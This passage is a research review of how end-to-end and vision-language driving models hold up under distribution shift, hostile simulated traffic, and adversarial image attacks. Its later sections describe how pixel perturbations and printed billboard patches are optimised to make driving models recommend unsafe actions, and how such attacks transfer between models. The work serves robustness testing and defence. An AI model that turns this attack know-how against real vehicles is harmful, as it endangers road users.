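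In the new cities, the overall scores of planners that learn by imitating people fell by up to 76%. Rule-based planners' scores also fell a lot, mostly because they made less progress, but these planners had the fewest collisions.

These are not matched pairs, because the street layouts, driving habits and number of pedestrians all changed together, and the scenarios include pedestrian areas and car parks. Canevaro and colleagues also relaxed several pass limits for the new scenarios, including the limit on how far the car may leave the drivable area, which they raised from 0.3 m to 3 m. We therefore can't tell from the 76% which change made performance worse, and the figure might have been larger under the original limits.

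A separate set of tests adds errors to the car's acceleration and steering commands. One type of error is jitter, for which the simulator draws a new random value at every step. The other drifts, so that each error depends on the last:

next error = error − 2 × error × Δt + σ × √Δt × random number

Here Δt is the length of a simulation step in seconds, σ sets the strength of the errors, and the random number is drawn from a standard normal distribution. Each error fades over about half a second, which is long enough to push the car steadily in one direction, as a crosswind might.

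At the strongest setting, the typical acceleration error is 1.5 m/s² for jitter and 0.75 m/s² for drift. Drift still affects the car's motion more, because its successive errors tend to have the same sign. With ten steps per second and no correction, four seconds of drift would typically change the car's speed by about 1.4 m/s, compared with 0.95 m/s for jitter.

Imitation planners failed to correct the drift. CaRL, a planner trained with reinforcement learning in simulation, lost at most 8% of its score even with strong errors. This fits covariate shift as an explanation, since CaRL faced the results of its own mistakes during training. But CaRL is only one planner, and its design may matter as much as its training.

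*When Planners Meet Reality* (2025) provides some independent support. It tested 14 planners in nuPlan with traffic controlled by a learned model, which reacts more realistically. The planners trained in closed loop performed best and most consistently. In the most extreme scenarios, however, all the learned planners deteriorated abruptly, while the rule-based ones maintained reasonable basic behaviour.

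### Driving on the other side of the road

Fang and colleagues trained the SparseDrive model only on nuScenes recordings from Boston, where traffic keeps right. Its open-loop collision rate was 0.01% in Boston and between 0.10% and 0.51% in three districts of Singapore, where traffic keeps left.

In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied six released models on both sides of the road, using real images with a pedestrian near the car's path. The test was open-loop and did not use a simulator. They erased the pedestrian from one copy of each image and darkened another copy to resemble night, then measured how far each change moved the planned path. A separate detector found the pedestrian in 8.5% of the images with the pedestrian erased and 90% of the darkened ones.

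For every model, erasing the pedestrian moved the plans less than half as far as darkening the image did. Yang and colleagues then looked at 787 cases in which the plan made without the pedestrian would have come within 1 m of the person. Leaving the pedestrian visible both shifted the plan by at least half a metre and added at least half a metre of clearance in only 15 of these cases (1.9%).

Most of the recorded cars were standing still, so the researchers often gave the models a false speed of 4 or 8 m/s. Images from a stationary car then contradicted the speed reading, which might have made the models look less responsive than they are. But using only true speeds made little difference, and there was one genuine avoidance in 53 cases. This kind of test would also miss any reaction in a later frame.

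The study also shows that a model can have a safety margin without responding to the hazard. DiffusionDrive planned to travel about half as far as the human driver, and SimLingo more than twice as far. At 8 m/s, DiffusionDrive's plans hit the pedestrian in 7.6% of cases and SimLingo's in 40.5%. With the pedestrian erased, the rates were 9.2% and 36.6%, so the pedestrian's presence made little difference to either model's plans. DiffusionDrive avoided the pedestrian mainly because its plans were short, and further training that lengthened them could remove the margin.

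To test whether results carry over, Yang and colleagues fixed seven predictions using 88 Boston images before they analysed 148 images from Singapore. Four predictions held for the five models covered by the test:

- Darkening the image still moved every plan more than erasing the pedestrian.
- The models kept nearly the same order for how far they planned to travel.
- Their order for steadiness, meaning how little a plan changes when an irrelevant pedestrian disappears, was similar enough to meet the threshold set in advance.
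- SimLingo still collided most.

The actual values were less stable. Only 60% of them stayed within the 95% intervals measured in Boston, short of the predicted 70%.

Standard scores did not predict well how the models behaved near pedestrians. AutoVLA ranked first of the six models on all 783 Singapore scenes in NAVSIM's test set but fifth on the 246 with a pedestrian near the car's path. The models' NAVSIM leaderboard scores had a rank correlation of only 0.09 with how often they stayed at least 1.5 seconds away from pedestrians in those 246 scenes. How often they kept that margin in Boston had a correlation of 0.77 with the Singapore result. With only six models this is tentative, but it suggests that measuring the margin directly predicts the margin elsewhere better than a general score does.

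### Turns in reconstructed scenes

CARLA's images come from a game engine. Some newer simulators build three-dimensional scenes from real driving recordings and render the view from wherever the simulated car goes. They combine realistic images with closed-loop driving, which neither CARLA nor NAVSIM does.

*LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) collects 269 turns from three such simulators: AlpaSim, Odyssey and HUGSIM. A car fails if it leaves the road, causes a collision, does not take the turn, stalls or never reaches the junction. Crossing a lane marking or running a red light does not count as a failure.

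| Model | NAVSIM v2 score | AlpaSim turns passed | Odyssey turns passed | HUGSIM turns passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WA-JEPA | 91.7 | 9% | 33% | 68% |
| DrivoR | 90.1 | 13% | 38% | 54% |
| AutoVLA | 89.2 | 19% | 13% | 42% |
| garage | 88.6 | 54% | 41% | 51% |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | not scored | 66% | 28% | 42% |
| UniAD | not scored | 4% | 9% | 57% |
| Recorded human drive | 94.5 | 100% | 89% | 88% |

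On NAVSIM's own turns, the four models with a score succeeded in 86% to 95% of cases, even under a stricter rule, but the six models averaged only 36% in the reconstructed scenes. Only about a tenth of the failures were collisions with vehicles. For some models, the main difficulty was turning itself. WA-JEPA, DrivoR and garage passed at least 87% of straight stretches of the same length on Odyssey.

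To find out why turns fail, the researchers started each HUGSIM turn from eight slightly different positions, headings or speeds. For most models, 23% to 41% of the turns succeeded from some starts and failed from others. Ten metres before the junction, four in five runs were still within 2° of the headings that led to success. The runs diverged inside the junction, when a small heading error grew instead of shrinking.

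The team tested this explanation by rotating the car as it entered turns it would otherwise pass. With a 4° rotation towards the inside of the turn, garage failed 3 of 17 turns and the team's own model failed 5 of 27. WA-JEPA failed 14 of 44 with a rotation towards the outside. For each model, rotating the car the other way caused no failures. A 5 cm sideways shift caused only one failure in 176 runs, but it was a much smaller disturbance, since an uncorrected 4° error puts the car 70 cm off its line after 10 m.

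They also rotated the plans in failed turns to cancel the car's heading error, typically by less than 2° at a time. This rescued 36 of 71 turns, compared with 3 when they chose the direction at random. The correction requires knowing the human driver's path, so it is a way to diagnose the failures and not a remedy.

As a remedy, Gao and colleagues retrained part of openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system whose model was not designed to turn at junctions. Training on human driving raised its success rate on AlpaSim turns from 19% to 51%. They then let it drive in AlpaSim and trained it to recover from the positions it reached, which raised the rate to 76%. Over the two stages, its success rate also rose from 11% to 56% on Odyssey and from 3% to 47% on HUGSIM, although none of the training runs came from either simulator.

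More training on deliberate disturbances was less useful. The model recovered from 23 of 27 artificial pushes, compared with 14 for a version trained equally long without them, but it did not get better at ordinary turns in any of the simulators. A model may therefore do well on a perturbation test because it has practiced that kind of perturbation, without getting better at avoiding the failures that occur naturally.

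The low pass rates depend on the simulator as well as the model. When the researchers replaced Odyssey's controller with one like AlpaSim's, their model passed only half as many turns. Five models, including the researchers' own, passed 64% of turns on simulators that their developers had used for training or for reporting results, and 36% on the other two.

Collision and time-to-collision scores can also be misleading when a car stops making progress. *Lao Siji* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared seven models on HUGSIM. Unmodified openpilot did best on both measures, but it often stalled and completed only 22% of the route on average. Bench2Drive's comfort score has a similar flaw. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues found that it had a correlation of 0.97 with the time a car spent standing still. Such scores can therefore improve if unfamiliar conditions make a car stop.

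### Whether rankings survive a shift

A developer choosing between models may only need their ranking to stay the same, even if every score falls. The table gives rank correlations between results before and after a change, or between two simulators. Yang and colleagues published the correlations for the Boston–Singapore comparison, and the others are calculated from the published scores.

| Comparison | Models | Rank correlation |
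|---|---|---|
| Clean and noisy images, Bench2Drive Driving Score | 5 | 0.30 |
| Clean and noisy images, NAVSIM PDM Score | 7 | 0.29 |
| Ordinary and changed routes, Fail2Drive success rate | 7 | 0.82 |
| Boston and Singapore, planned distance | 5 | 0.90 |
| Boston and Singapore, steadiness | 5 | 0.60 |
| AlpaSim and Odyssey, turns passed | 6 | 0.37 |
| Odyssey and HUGSIM, turns passed | 6 | 0.06 |
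| AlpaSim and HUGSIM, turns passed | 6 | −0.84 |

Fail2Drive's correlation of 0.82 comes from the large gap between strong and weak models. Among the four strongest, the correlation is zero. Developers can still use the benchmark to choose TransFuser++ over UniAD, but the ordinary routes give little help in choosing between TransFuser++ and SimLingo. The same problem affects NAVSIM, where the seven clean scores lie within 4.3 points of one another and noise can easily reorder them.

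A correlation of 0.60 or more could also be due to chance, since five models in random order would reach it about one time in six. The figure of −0.84 is imprecise too, because HUGSIM has few distinct places and most differences between models there are within the margin of error. It also reflects the advantage that the two best models on AlpaSim had from being developed with that simulator.

Fail2Drive changes one element of a route, so a change in the models' ranking points to a specific weakness. Moving from AlpaSim to HUGSIM changes the places, the rendering and the controller together, which is closer to what happens when a car leaves the laboratory but harder to interpret. Planned distance, the most stable result in the table, reflects a simple tendency of each model and does not combine safety with progress.

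Even if the models' ranking stayed the same, the best model might not be safe enough. TransFuser++ ranked first on Fail2Drive's changed routes but failed 39% of them.

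## Simulator tests with hostile or rare traffic

On real roads, danger often comes from another driver who cuts in, pulls out or drifts across the centre line. Changing the weather, city or roadside objects has little effect on how other road users behave, and recorded traffic contains few of these dangerous moments, so researchers use software to search for them.

### How a search works

The researchers describe another vehicle's path with a few numbers, such as when it changes lane and how fast it moves sideways, or they take candidate paths from a model trained on real traffic. They score each candidate for collision risk and plausibility, run the tested system against the best ones, and keep the cases in which it crashes or nearly crashes. In many searches, they then make small changes to the best candidates and repeat the process.

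Geng, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Driving in Corner Case*, score each path by multiplying three terms:

score = p × c^w₁ × e^(−w₂ × J)

Here p is the probability that a traffic-prediction model assigns to the path, J measures how jerky the motion is, and w₁ and w₂ are weights. The collision term c is γ^(t − 1), where γ is between 0 and 1 and t is the time step at which the path would first hit the tested car, so an earlier collision gets a higher score.

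### A cut-in on a motorway

Suppose a tested car is travelling at 25 m/s (90 km/h) when a car in the next lane, travelling at 15 m/s, moves into its lane at a sideways speed of 1 m/s. Because of a fault, the tested car's software ignores the other car until that car's centre crosses the lane marking. The tested car then reacts in 0.5 s and brakes at 6 m/s².

UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, includes a model of a "competent and careful" driver as a standard for comparison. This driver notices a cut-in once the other car is 0.375 m from the centre of its own lane. According to *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval* (Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman, 2024), the driver starts braking 1.15 s later and takes another 0.6 s to reach a deceleration of 7.6 m/s².

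If the lanes are 3.5 m wide, the tested car starts braking 1.875 s after the other car passes the 0.375 m point. The cars are closing at 10 m/s, so the gap it needs at that point is:

gap needed = 10 × 1.875 + 10² / (2 × 6) = 27.1 m

The reference driver needs about 21 m. The table shows three candidate cut-ins with made-up probabilities and equally smooth motion. Both weights are 1, γ is 0.9 and each time step is 0.1 s. The scores assume that the tested car doesn't brake.

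| Gap | Probability | Score × 1,000 | Tested car | Reference driver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 m | 2% | 3.3 | Crashes | Crashes |
| 24 m | 3% | 2.7 | Crashes | 3.0 m to spare |
| 30 m | 5% | 2.4 | 2.9 m to spare | 9.0 m to spare |

The 24 m case is the most useful because the tested car crashes where a careful driver would not. But the formula ranks the 18 m case first because the collision comes sooner, even though that case is the least likely of the three. A search that rewards early collisions can therefore drift towards crashes that leave little time to react.

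The 18 m crash is still physically avoidable. Without the fault, the tested car would need a gap of only 13.3 m, because it reacts faster than the reference driver. A rule that discards every crash the reference driver can't avoid would discard this evidence of the fault.

### Hostile traffic in realistic camera images

Geng and colleagues built this kind of search into a closed-loop platform for models trained on real camera images. They used 500 segments of real traffic from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset and ran each twice. In the first run, the other vehicles repeat their recorded motion while the tested model drives. For the second run, a prediction model generates 32 paths for a nearby vehicle. The platform scores each one against the path the tested car took in the first run and selects the path with the highest score. In both runs, an image generator converts the positions of vehicles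 and lane markings into camera views.

| Measure, out of 100 | UniAD, ordinary | UniAD, hostile | VAD, ordinary | VAD, hostile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segments completed | 86.7 | 39.8 | 80.6 | 40.8 |
| Collision check | 89.2 | 55.0 | 85.4 | 57.4 |
| Time-to-collision check | 85.1 | 66.1 | 83.5 | 73.3 |
| PDM Score | 72.1 | 43.0 | 67.4 | 44.6 |
| Closed-loop score | 68.3 | 35.6 | 61.5 | 34.0 |

The closed-loop score is the average PDM Score multiplied by the share of the route completed, so it is not comparable with CARLA's Driving Score. It fell by 48% for UniAD and 45% for VAD. Scores for staying on the road hardly changed, so collisions account for most of the loss. VAD overtook UniAD on the PDM Score, but the two were not given the same test, because the platform chose the hostile paths separately for each model.

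Geng and colleagues attribute the failures to the traffic rather than to image quality. Both runs use generated images, so poor images alone can't explain the drop, though they may have made it larger. UniAD's average precision in detecting objects was 37.9 on real images and 18.5 on generated ones, and a car that detects others late may cope with calm traffic but not with a sudden cut-in. The scoring formula also ignores whether the tested car could have escaped, so we can't tell from the results how many of the crashes a careful driver would have avoided.

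### Scenes with a known safe path

In *Challenger*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) made Adv-nuSc, an open-loop dataset of 156 scenes, by altering one vehicle's path in scenes from the nuScenes validation set. Their search penalizes paths that leave the road or hit anything and rewards those that come close to the tested car. It selects good paths and varies them over five rounds. A generator then renders the finished scene as video from six cameras. The software discards any scene in which the human driver's recorded path would no longer be safe.

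Xu and colleagues also rendered the original scenes with the same generator, which separates the effect of the hostile vehicle from the effect of the artificial images. The table gives each model's average collision rate over its three-second plans.

| Model | Real images | Same scenes, rendered | Adv-nuSc |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 0.29% | 0.32% | 3.95% |
| VAD | 0.26% | 0.37% | 7.05% |
| SparseDrive | 0.11% | 0.16% | 1.03% |
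| DiffusionDrive | 0.10% | 0.16% | 1.67% |

The hostile vehicle made collisions 7 to 19 times as frequent as in the rendered originals. Many scenes that made one model fail also made others fail, so the search found more than quirks of individual models. In one failure, UniAD predicted that a vehicle overtaking on the right would turn right, and did not yield to it.

Because Adv-nuSc guarantees that the human's original path is safe in every scene, a planner can pass without reacting to the hostile vehicle. The small network without cameras that did so well on nuScenes might do well here too, since it reproduces the human's path closely. Adv-nuSc therefore tests whether a model avoids steering into danger, but it never requires an evasive manoeuvre.

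Later results suggest limited progress. *FocalAD* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports a collision rate of 0.97% for a model designed to focus more on nearby vehicles. That is 15.6% lower than the 1.15% it reports for SparseDrive, but only about 6% lower than the 1.03% that Xu and colleagues measured.

### Collisions that require action

Ljungbergh, Tonderski and colleagues (2024) built *NeuroNCAP*, a closed-loop test in which the car will crash in about four seconds unless it brakes or steers. They based the test on 14 nuScenes sequences and on the scenarios of Euro NCAP, the European programme that rates the safety of new cars. In their hand-designed scenarios, another vehicle is stationary in the car's lane, approaching head-on or crossing from the side. They ran each scenario 100 times with small random changes.

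Ljungbergh and colleagues tested each model's plan with and without a correction step that adjusts it to avoid objects the model has detected. They also tested a simple rule that brakes when the model detects something less than two seconds away in a corridor ahead. The table gives collision rates.

| Driver | Stationary | Frontal | Side |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD, direct plan | 87.8% | 98.4% | 79.6% |
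| UniAD, corrected | 34.8% | 92.4% | 78.8% |
| VAD, direct plan | 96.2% | 99.6% | 81.6% |
| VAD, corrected | 28.7% | 73.6% | 49.8% |
| Braking rule, UniAD's detections | 9.6% | 100% | 100% |
| Braking rule, VAD's detections | 6.0% | 100% | 100% |

The stationary case is strong evidence of a planning fault. The braking rule nearly always stopped in time using the models' own detections, which shows that the crashes were avoidable and that the models usually had the information they needed but did not act on it.

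In the frontal case, braking can't prevent the crash because the other car keeps coming, but steering can. A standard based on a reference driver who only brakes would therefore wrongly classify every frontal scenario as unavoidable.

NeuroNCAP also gives partial credit for slowing down. A run without a collision scores 5, and a run with one scores:

score = 4 × (1 − impact speed / impact speed with no action)

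with a minimum of zero. A car that halves the impact speed gets 2 points. *VaViM and VaVAM* (2025) reports a record frontal score for its model, but that score is only 2.38.

The rendered images seem adequate for this purpose. On the original sequences, UniAD's detection score was 0.490 with real images and 0.489 with rendered ones, while VAD's dropped from 0.449 to 0.413. However, the simulator can't render pedestrians realistically, doesn't model tyre friction, and moves the other vehicle along a fixed path whatever the tested car does.

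*Gen-NCAP* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) automates much of the scenario design. Its software generates a three-dimensional object from a text description, and a vision-language model gives the object a path through a reconstructed nuScenes scene. A video model then cleans up the images. The benchmark has 300 closed-loop scenarios of eight types, built from 47 recordings.

All four models tested on Gen-NCAP crashed in most scenarios. The collision rates were 85.0% for DiffusionDrive, 85.3% for VAD, 86.3% for UniAD and 87.6% for SparseDrive. With 300 scenarios, differences this small could easily be due to chance. The Gen-NCAP score, which also depends on the car's speed at impact and on the type and size of the object, separates the models more clearly. VAD scores highest, with 39.4 out of 100, while DiffusionDrive scores 27.5 despite having the lowest collision rate.

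None of Gen-NCAP's measures compares the models with a reference driver, so an 85% collision rate could mean that the models drive poorly, that a collision is almost unavoidable in many of the scenarios, or both.

### Could a careful driver have avoided the crash?

Critics object that the crashes found by scenario searches may involve motion no real vehicle could make, or may be impossible for the tested car to avoid. Xiao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles*, show that this is a serious problem. They generated crashes with several methods, then replayed each one with a reference driver in place of the tested system. The other vehicle kept the same path, and the reference driver followed the tested car's route but could brake.

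| Method | Crashes the reference driver avoids | Time steps with infeasible motion |
|---|---|---|
| STRIVE | 7.3% | 36.4% |
| Bezier-CAT | 21.1% | 73.1% |
| SafeSim | 44.8% | 12.9% |
| CARS | 88.7% | 0.04% |

Motion counts as infeasible here if it exceeds set limits on acceleration, sideways acceleration or jerk. By this standard, only about 7% of STRIVE's crashes are evidence against the tested system. The researchers designed CARS to produce crashes that the reference driver could avoid, so its lead is expected. Its results still show that a search can find many crashes without relying on impossible ones.

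Limits on acceleration rule out impossible motion but allow absurd behaviour, such as a driver who repeatedly swerves at the tested car. *SaFeR* (2026) uses a stricter constraint, selecting only moves to which a learned traffic model gives a high probability, and reports smooth and feasible motion. This makes individual moves more believable but could exclude the rare behaviour the search is meant to find. A model trained on ordinary driving may give a very low probability to a drunk driver on the wrong side of the road, even though such drivers exist.

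Using a reference driver, like the rule-based expert in Fail2Drive, is a more direct way to answer the objection, but the result depends on which driver is chosen. Xiao and colleagues used three reference models, which avoided 79.7%, 88.7% and 97.1% of the CARS crashes. All three avoided the crash in 73.8% of cases, and all three failed in only 2.2%. The main model avoided only 57.5% of the crashes generated at roundabouts, partly because it can't steer around a conflict.

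The reference drivers also differ from real ones. Olleja and colleagues tested the regulation's two models on 38 cut-ins in which human drivers in the United States had narrowly avoided a crash. The model used in the motorway example generally braked later than the humans and crashed in three cases. The other, which Xiao and colleagues used as their main standard, braked much earlier than the humans. An overly cautious reference driver makes more crashes look avoidable, so the tested system looks worse.

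The comparison is somewhat unfair to the first model because the sample contains only near-crashes, which leaves out drivers who reacted too late and crashed. Three crashes in 38 cases therefore do not prove that the model is worse than a typical careful driver, though its generally late braking is a reason to doubt the model.

Simpler tests of avoidability have problems too. *Teach-to-Crash* (2026) counts a crash as avoidable if, at some moment in the last two seconds, the car had at least 5 m of room to the side or enough clear road ahead to stop. At 15 m/s, the test requires 18.8 m of clear road, which includes a fixed 1.5 m margin but no allowance for reaction time. *Teach-to-Crash* treats an "avoidable" result as only weak evidence of a correctable fault.

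### From a fault to a crash rate

One believable, avoidable crash is enough to show a fault, but the risk also depends on how often the situation occurs. In the motorway example, the fault causes a crash whenever the gap is between 13.3 m and 27.1 m. The fault adds one crash per million miles if such cut-ins happen once in a million miles, and 100 if they happen once in 10,000 miles. The searches behind Adv-nuSc and the December 2025 platform do not measure how often their scenarios occur, so their collision rates are not estimates of risk on the road.

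In *TeraSim*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2025) try to supply the missing frequencies of dangerous events. Their simulator bases ordinary traffic on real driving data and adds events such as a driver failing to yield or a pedestrian running across on a red light. Each event has a trigger condition, a resulting behaviour and a probability, which the researchers adjust to match real crash statistics. The software uses importance sampling to estimate the crash rate faster.

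They used it to test the planning software of Autoware, an open-source driving system. The simulator gave the planner the exact positions of surrounding objects and the state of the traffic lights directly. After about 6,000 runs, they estimated 0.00416 crashes per mile, or one every 240 miles. Their figure for human drivers is 0.00000186 per mile, or one every 540,000 miles, so the planner's rate is more than 2,000 times as high.

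The comparison supports the conclusion that this planner drives badly in this simulated traffic. Perception errors can't be the reason, and the gap would remain wide even if the simulated dangers were ten times too frequent. The figure is much less reliable as a prediction for the road, where sensors would add errors but a safety driver or a separate emergency-braking system might prevent some crashes. The result also applies only to this planner, not to automated vehicles in general.

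The two rates may not count the same events either. The human figure is close to the 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles in Kalra and Paddock's calculation, and drivers do not report every minor bump. A simulator can record every contact. A fairer comparison would run a realistic model of a human driver through the same simulated traffic and count crashes the same way.

Neither rate separates crashes by who caused them. In another TeraSim test, a car cut in front of the Autoware vehicle, which braked to a stop and then pulled away so slowly that the vehicle behind ran into it. Sun and colleagues do not consider Autoware the main cause, but they argue that its caution contributed. A test that ended once the Autoware vehicle had avoided the cut-in would have counted as a success.

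## Adversarial changes to camera images, tested on driving models

The traffic searches vary another vehicle's path to find dangerous situations. An attacker can use a similar search to change only the pixels of the camera image, so that the model misjudges a scene it would normally handle.

### The search for a harmful image

If x is the camera image and δ is a change to it, the attacker is looking for:

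worst error = maximum, over all allowed δ, of error(x + δ)

The attacker decides what counts as an error, such as a planned path that leaves the road. Researchers usually limit δ, the change to the image, in one of two ways. A pixel bound lets every pixel change slightly, for example by up to 8 levels on the usual scale from 0 to 255. A patch may carry any pattern but covers only a small part of the scene. Researchers usually optimise a patch for its average effect over many positions, sizes and lighting conditions, because its appearance in the camera image changes as the car moves.

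An attacker who has the model's internal parameters can calculate how each pixel affects the error. An attacker who can only query the model has to submit many images and compare the outputs. An attacker with neither kind of access can optimise the image changes against a different model, but they may not work on the target.

A digital attack alters the image between the camera and the model, so it requires access to the vehicle's electronics. A physical attack needs only a printed pattern or a hacked display, but the pattern must still work after printing, in glare, and at different distances and viewing angles. In many tests described as physical, researchers avoid these difficulties by adding the pattern in software.

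### Planners that choose among candidate paths

Many recent planners start with a fixed set of candidate paths, use a neural network to score each one for the current scene, and follow the one with the highest score. *Off the Rails* (Bouzidi, Mkpong and colleagues, 2026) attacks four such planners on NAVSIM and argues that this final selection step is a weak point.

Suppose the car in the braking example, with a stopped vehicle 40 m ahead, gives "brake" a score of 0.51 and "hold speed" 0.49. An image change that lowers the first score and raises the second by 0.015 reverses their order, and the car drives into the vehicle at full speed. If a planner instead calculated its braking directly and the same change weakened it by 3%, the car would lose about 0.6 m of its 13.75 m margin. Real planners score up to thousands of candidates, many of them nearly identical, so most reversals would be harmless,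 but the attack searches for the harmful ones. None of the four planners has a separate geometric check that could reject an unsafe candidate that scored highest.

This mechanism is plausible, but all four planners in the study score candidates, so the study doesn't show that doing so makes planners more vulnerable than other designs. Bouzidi and colleagues also derive mathematical upper limits on how far a pixel change can move the path. These limits allow large deviations but don't prove that they occur.

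In the digital attack, the attacker knew the model and could change the front camera's pixels by up to 8 levels. In the patch attack, software pasted a pattern over half of the box around a nearby vehicle.

| Planner | Fall in PDM Score, digital | Scenes with a collision, digital | Fall in PDM Score, patch | Scenes with a collision, patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 60.0% | 1.0% → 38.4% | 13.4% | 1.3% → 13.6% |
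| GTRS-DP | 80.1% | 11.3% → 50.7% | 2.9% | 9.3% → 10.7% |
| GTRS-Aug | 72.9% | 9.5% → 45.0% | 7.4% | 2.6% → 9.1% |
| GTRS-Dense | 39.8% | 7.9% → 25.8% | 3.3% | 0.7% → 2.9% |

The digital attack lowered scores by 39.8% to 80.1% and raised collision rates to between 25.8% and 50.7%. (The 60.4% that the paper's conclusion gives as the highest collision rate is GTRS-DP's rate of leaving the road.) DiffusionDrive failed the time-to-collision check in 52.7% of scenes, up from 4.3%.

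Of the models tested, GTRS-DP was the most affected by the digital attack and the least affected by the patch, so resistance to one was a poor guide to resistance to the other. The patch results are probably still too favourable to the attacker, because Bouzidi and colleagues optimised a separate patch for each recorded drive and tested it on the same drive. A real attacker would have to design the patch before the car arrived.

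The study's attack success rates are much less informative than its collision rates. An attack counts as a success if it lowers the score at all, and by that standard patches with random patterns succeeded 42% to 55% of the time. Against GTRS-DP, the optimised patch's 61% success rate was only slightly above the random patch's 55%. On DiffusionDrive, by contrast, the optimised patch raised the collision rate to 13.6% and the random patch only to 2.2%, so most of the increase came from the optimisation.

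NAVSIM scores one short plan per scene, so these tests don't show whether a car would recover when the next image arrived. The main digital attack also takes one or two seconds to compute for each image, which is too slow for a live camera. That delay may not protect the car, because in a separate test, a single change computed in advance and added to every image lowered GTRS-DP's score by 75.6%, slightly more than computing a new change for each image did.

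### Patches against vision-language models

A vision-language model takes in images and produces text, so a driving version can describe the road and recommend an action. *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* (Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues, 2026) tested three such driving models in the CARLA simulator, with an attacker who could only query the model. In one scenario, the car approaches a pedestrian on a crossing at 30 km/h, and the attacker's patch is on a bus-shelter advertisement. In the other, the car travels at 85 km/h beside a concrete barrier, and a patch on a billboard is meant to make the model recommend turning right, into the barrier.

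| Model | Unsafe recommendation, no patch | Unsafe recommendation, patch |
|---|---|---|
| Dolphins | 3.8% | 76.0% |
| OmniDrive | 5.1% | 73.5% |
| LeapVAD | 6.3% | 75.0% |

These are percentages of frames, taken every half second, in which the model recommended the attacker's chosen action, not crash rates. Fernandez and colleagues call the experiments closed-loop, but they appear to have recorded each approach first and shown the frames to the models afterward. If so, a recommendation to accelerate never changed the next image, and the tests are open-loop as defined here.

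A car at 30 km/h needs about 10 m to stop, with the reaction time and braking of the earlier example. Between 30 m and 10 m from the crossing, the model analyses about five frames. Dolphins gave the unsafe answer in 73% of crossing frames. If its errors were independent, it would get all five frames wrong in about 21% of approaches, and a car that braked on any single correct answer would usually stop in time. But the errors came in runs averaging 6.2 to 7.8 consecutive frames, so the true share is probably much higher. The run lengths also need checking, because LeapVAD's average run in the billboard scenario is 7.8 frames, yet at a steady 85 km/h the car covers the 80 m over which the billboard is visible in 3.4 seconds, enough for only seven frames.

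The patch sometimes worked without hiding the pedestrian. LeapVAD mentioned a pedestrian in its descriptions of 48% of the attacked frames, but recommended accelerating in 68%. If both figures cover the same frames, then in at least 17% of them it mentioned the pedestrian and still recommended accelerating. A safety check that only checked whether the model had detected the pedestrian would miss these cases.

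Fernandez and colleagues use a scene with no patch as the baseline and report no test with a random pattern, so it is unclear how much of the effect came from the optimisation. However, the optimised billboard led Dolphins to produce "turn right" in 79% of frames, and a random one seems unlikely to do the same.

### Whether attacks carry over to other models

An attacker who puts up a poster will rarely know which software the passing cars use. The same group examined this problem with the same three models in *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues, 2025). The table shows how often each patch produced the unsafe recommendation at the crossing in their tests.

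| Patch made for | Tested on Dolphins | Tested on OmniDrive | Tested on LeapVAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphins | 76.0% | 58.3% | 62.1% |
| OmniDrive | 61.7% | 84.4% | 68.5% |
| LeapVAD | 65.2% | 72.1% | 71.7% |

Across both scenarios, the patches succeeded in 58% to 74% of frames on models they were not made for. The paper reports transfer rates of 73% to 92%, where the transfer rate is the success on the new model divided by the success on the original one. That formula gives 101% for the patch made for LeapVAD when tested on OmniDrive, but the paper prints 85%, apparently after dividing by the wrong model's result.

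The correction weakens one of the paper's explanations, that a patch made for one model works best on other models with similar image encoders (the part that turns pixels into features). Dolphins and LeapVAD are the two with similar encoders, but LeapVAD's patch worked better on OmniDrive than on Dolphins. With only five trials per combination, these differences may be due to chance. OmniDrive's result with its own patch at the crossing was 71.8% in the first study and 84.4% in this one.

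Small pixel changes transferred much less well between the NAVSIM planners. Bouzidi and colleagues found almost no effect when they applied changes between DiffusionDrive and the GTRS models, which use different encoders and image resolutions. Within the GTRS family, a change made for GTRS-DP lowered GTRS-Dense's score from 0.86 to 0.78. *Beyond Crash* (2026) also reports that its patches worked about as well on variants of a driving model that shared its encoder type as on a model whose parameters the attacker knew. A software update may therefore offer little protection if it leaves the encoder unchanged.

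Zeng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Flow Matching for Imperceptible Attacks on End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, tested whether images altered to attack one driving model also work against another. They used SimLingo, which is built on a vision-language model, and TransFuser, which is not. Their attack uses an image generator to make changes that are hard to notice, and it requires knowledge of part of the target model. They counted an attack as successful if the car collided, left the road or deviated far from its lane. Between 69% and 88% of attacks succeeded against the model they were made for. Images made for SimLingo succeeded against TransFuser only 12.8% of the time, while those made for TransFuser succeeded against SimLingo 46.7% of the time.

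The 46.7% is weak evidence of transfer. Five other attack methods scored between 45% and 51% in the same test, although they differ greatly in strength. One of them, which alters colours, reached 45% on SimLingo with images made for TransFuser but only 25% to 32% with images made for SimLingo. This is probably because SimLingo performs badly on TransFuser's images however they are altered. Testing unaltered or randomly altered images would settle the question, but the comparison includes neither. Zeng and colleagues conclude that any driving model with a Transformer, a common type of neural network, is highly susceptible, but a 12.8% success rate against TransFuser doesn't support that.

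Some attacks require no knowledge of the driving model. *AD²* (Sahu, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) simulated the blur that sound waves can cause by disturbing a camera's stabiliser, coloured strips from electromagnetic interference, and false objects added to the image. In closed-loop CARLA tests of TransFuser and a similar model, Driving Scores fell by up to 99%. The tests used a single 1.1 km route, so that figure may not hold elsewhere.

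### What a pixel bound represents

A change of 8 levels out of 255 is about 3% of the brightness range. The altered image shows the same road, so the correct plan is the same and any dangerous new plan is clearly the model's error. Researchers can also use the bound to measure a kind of margin in pixel levels. On one set of scenes, GTRS-Aug lost most of its resistance well before the standard bound of 8. Bouzidi and colleagues found that it collided in 30% of cases with a bound of 2 levels, 51% with 8 and 54% with 32.

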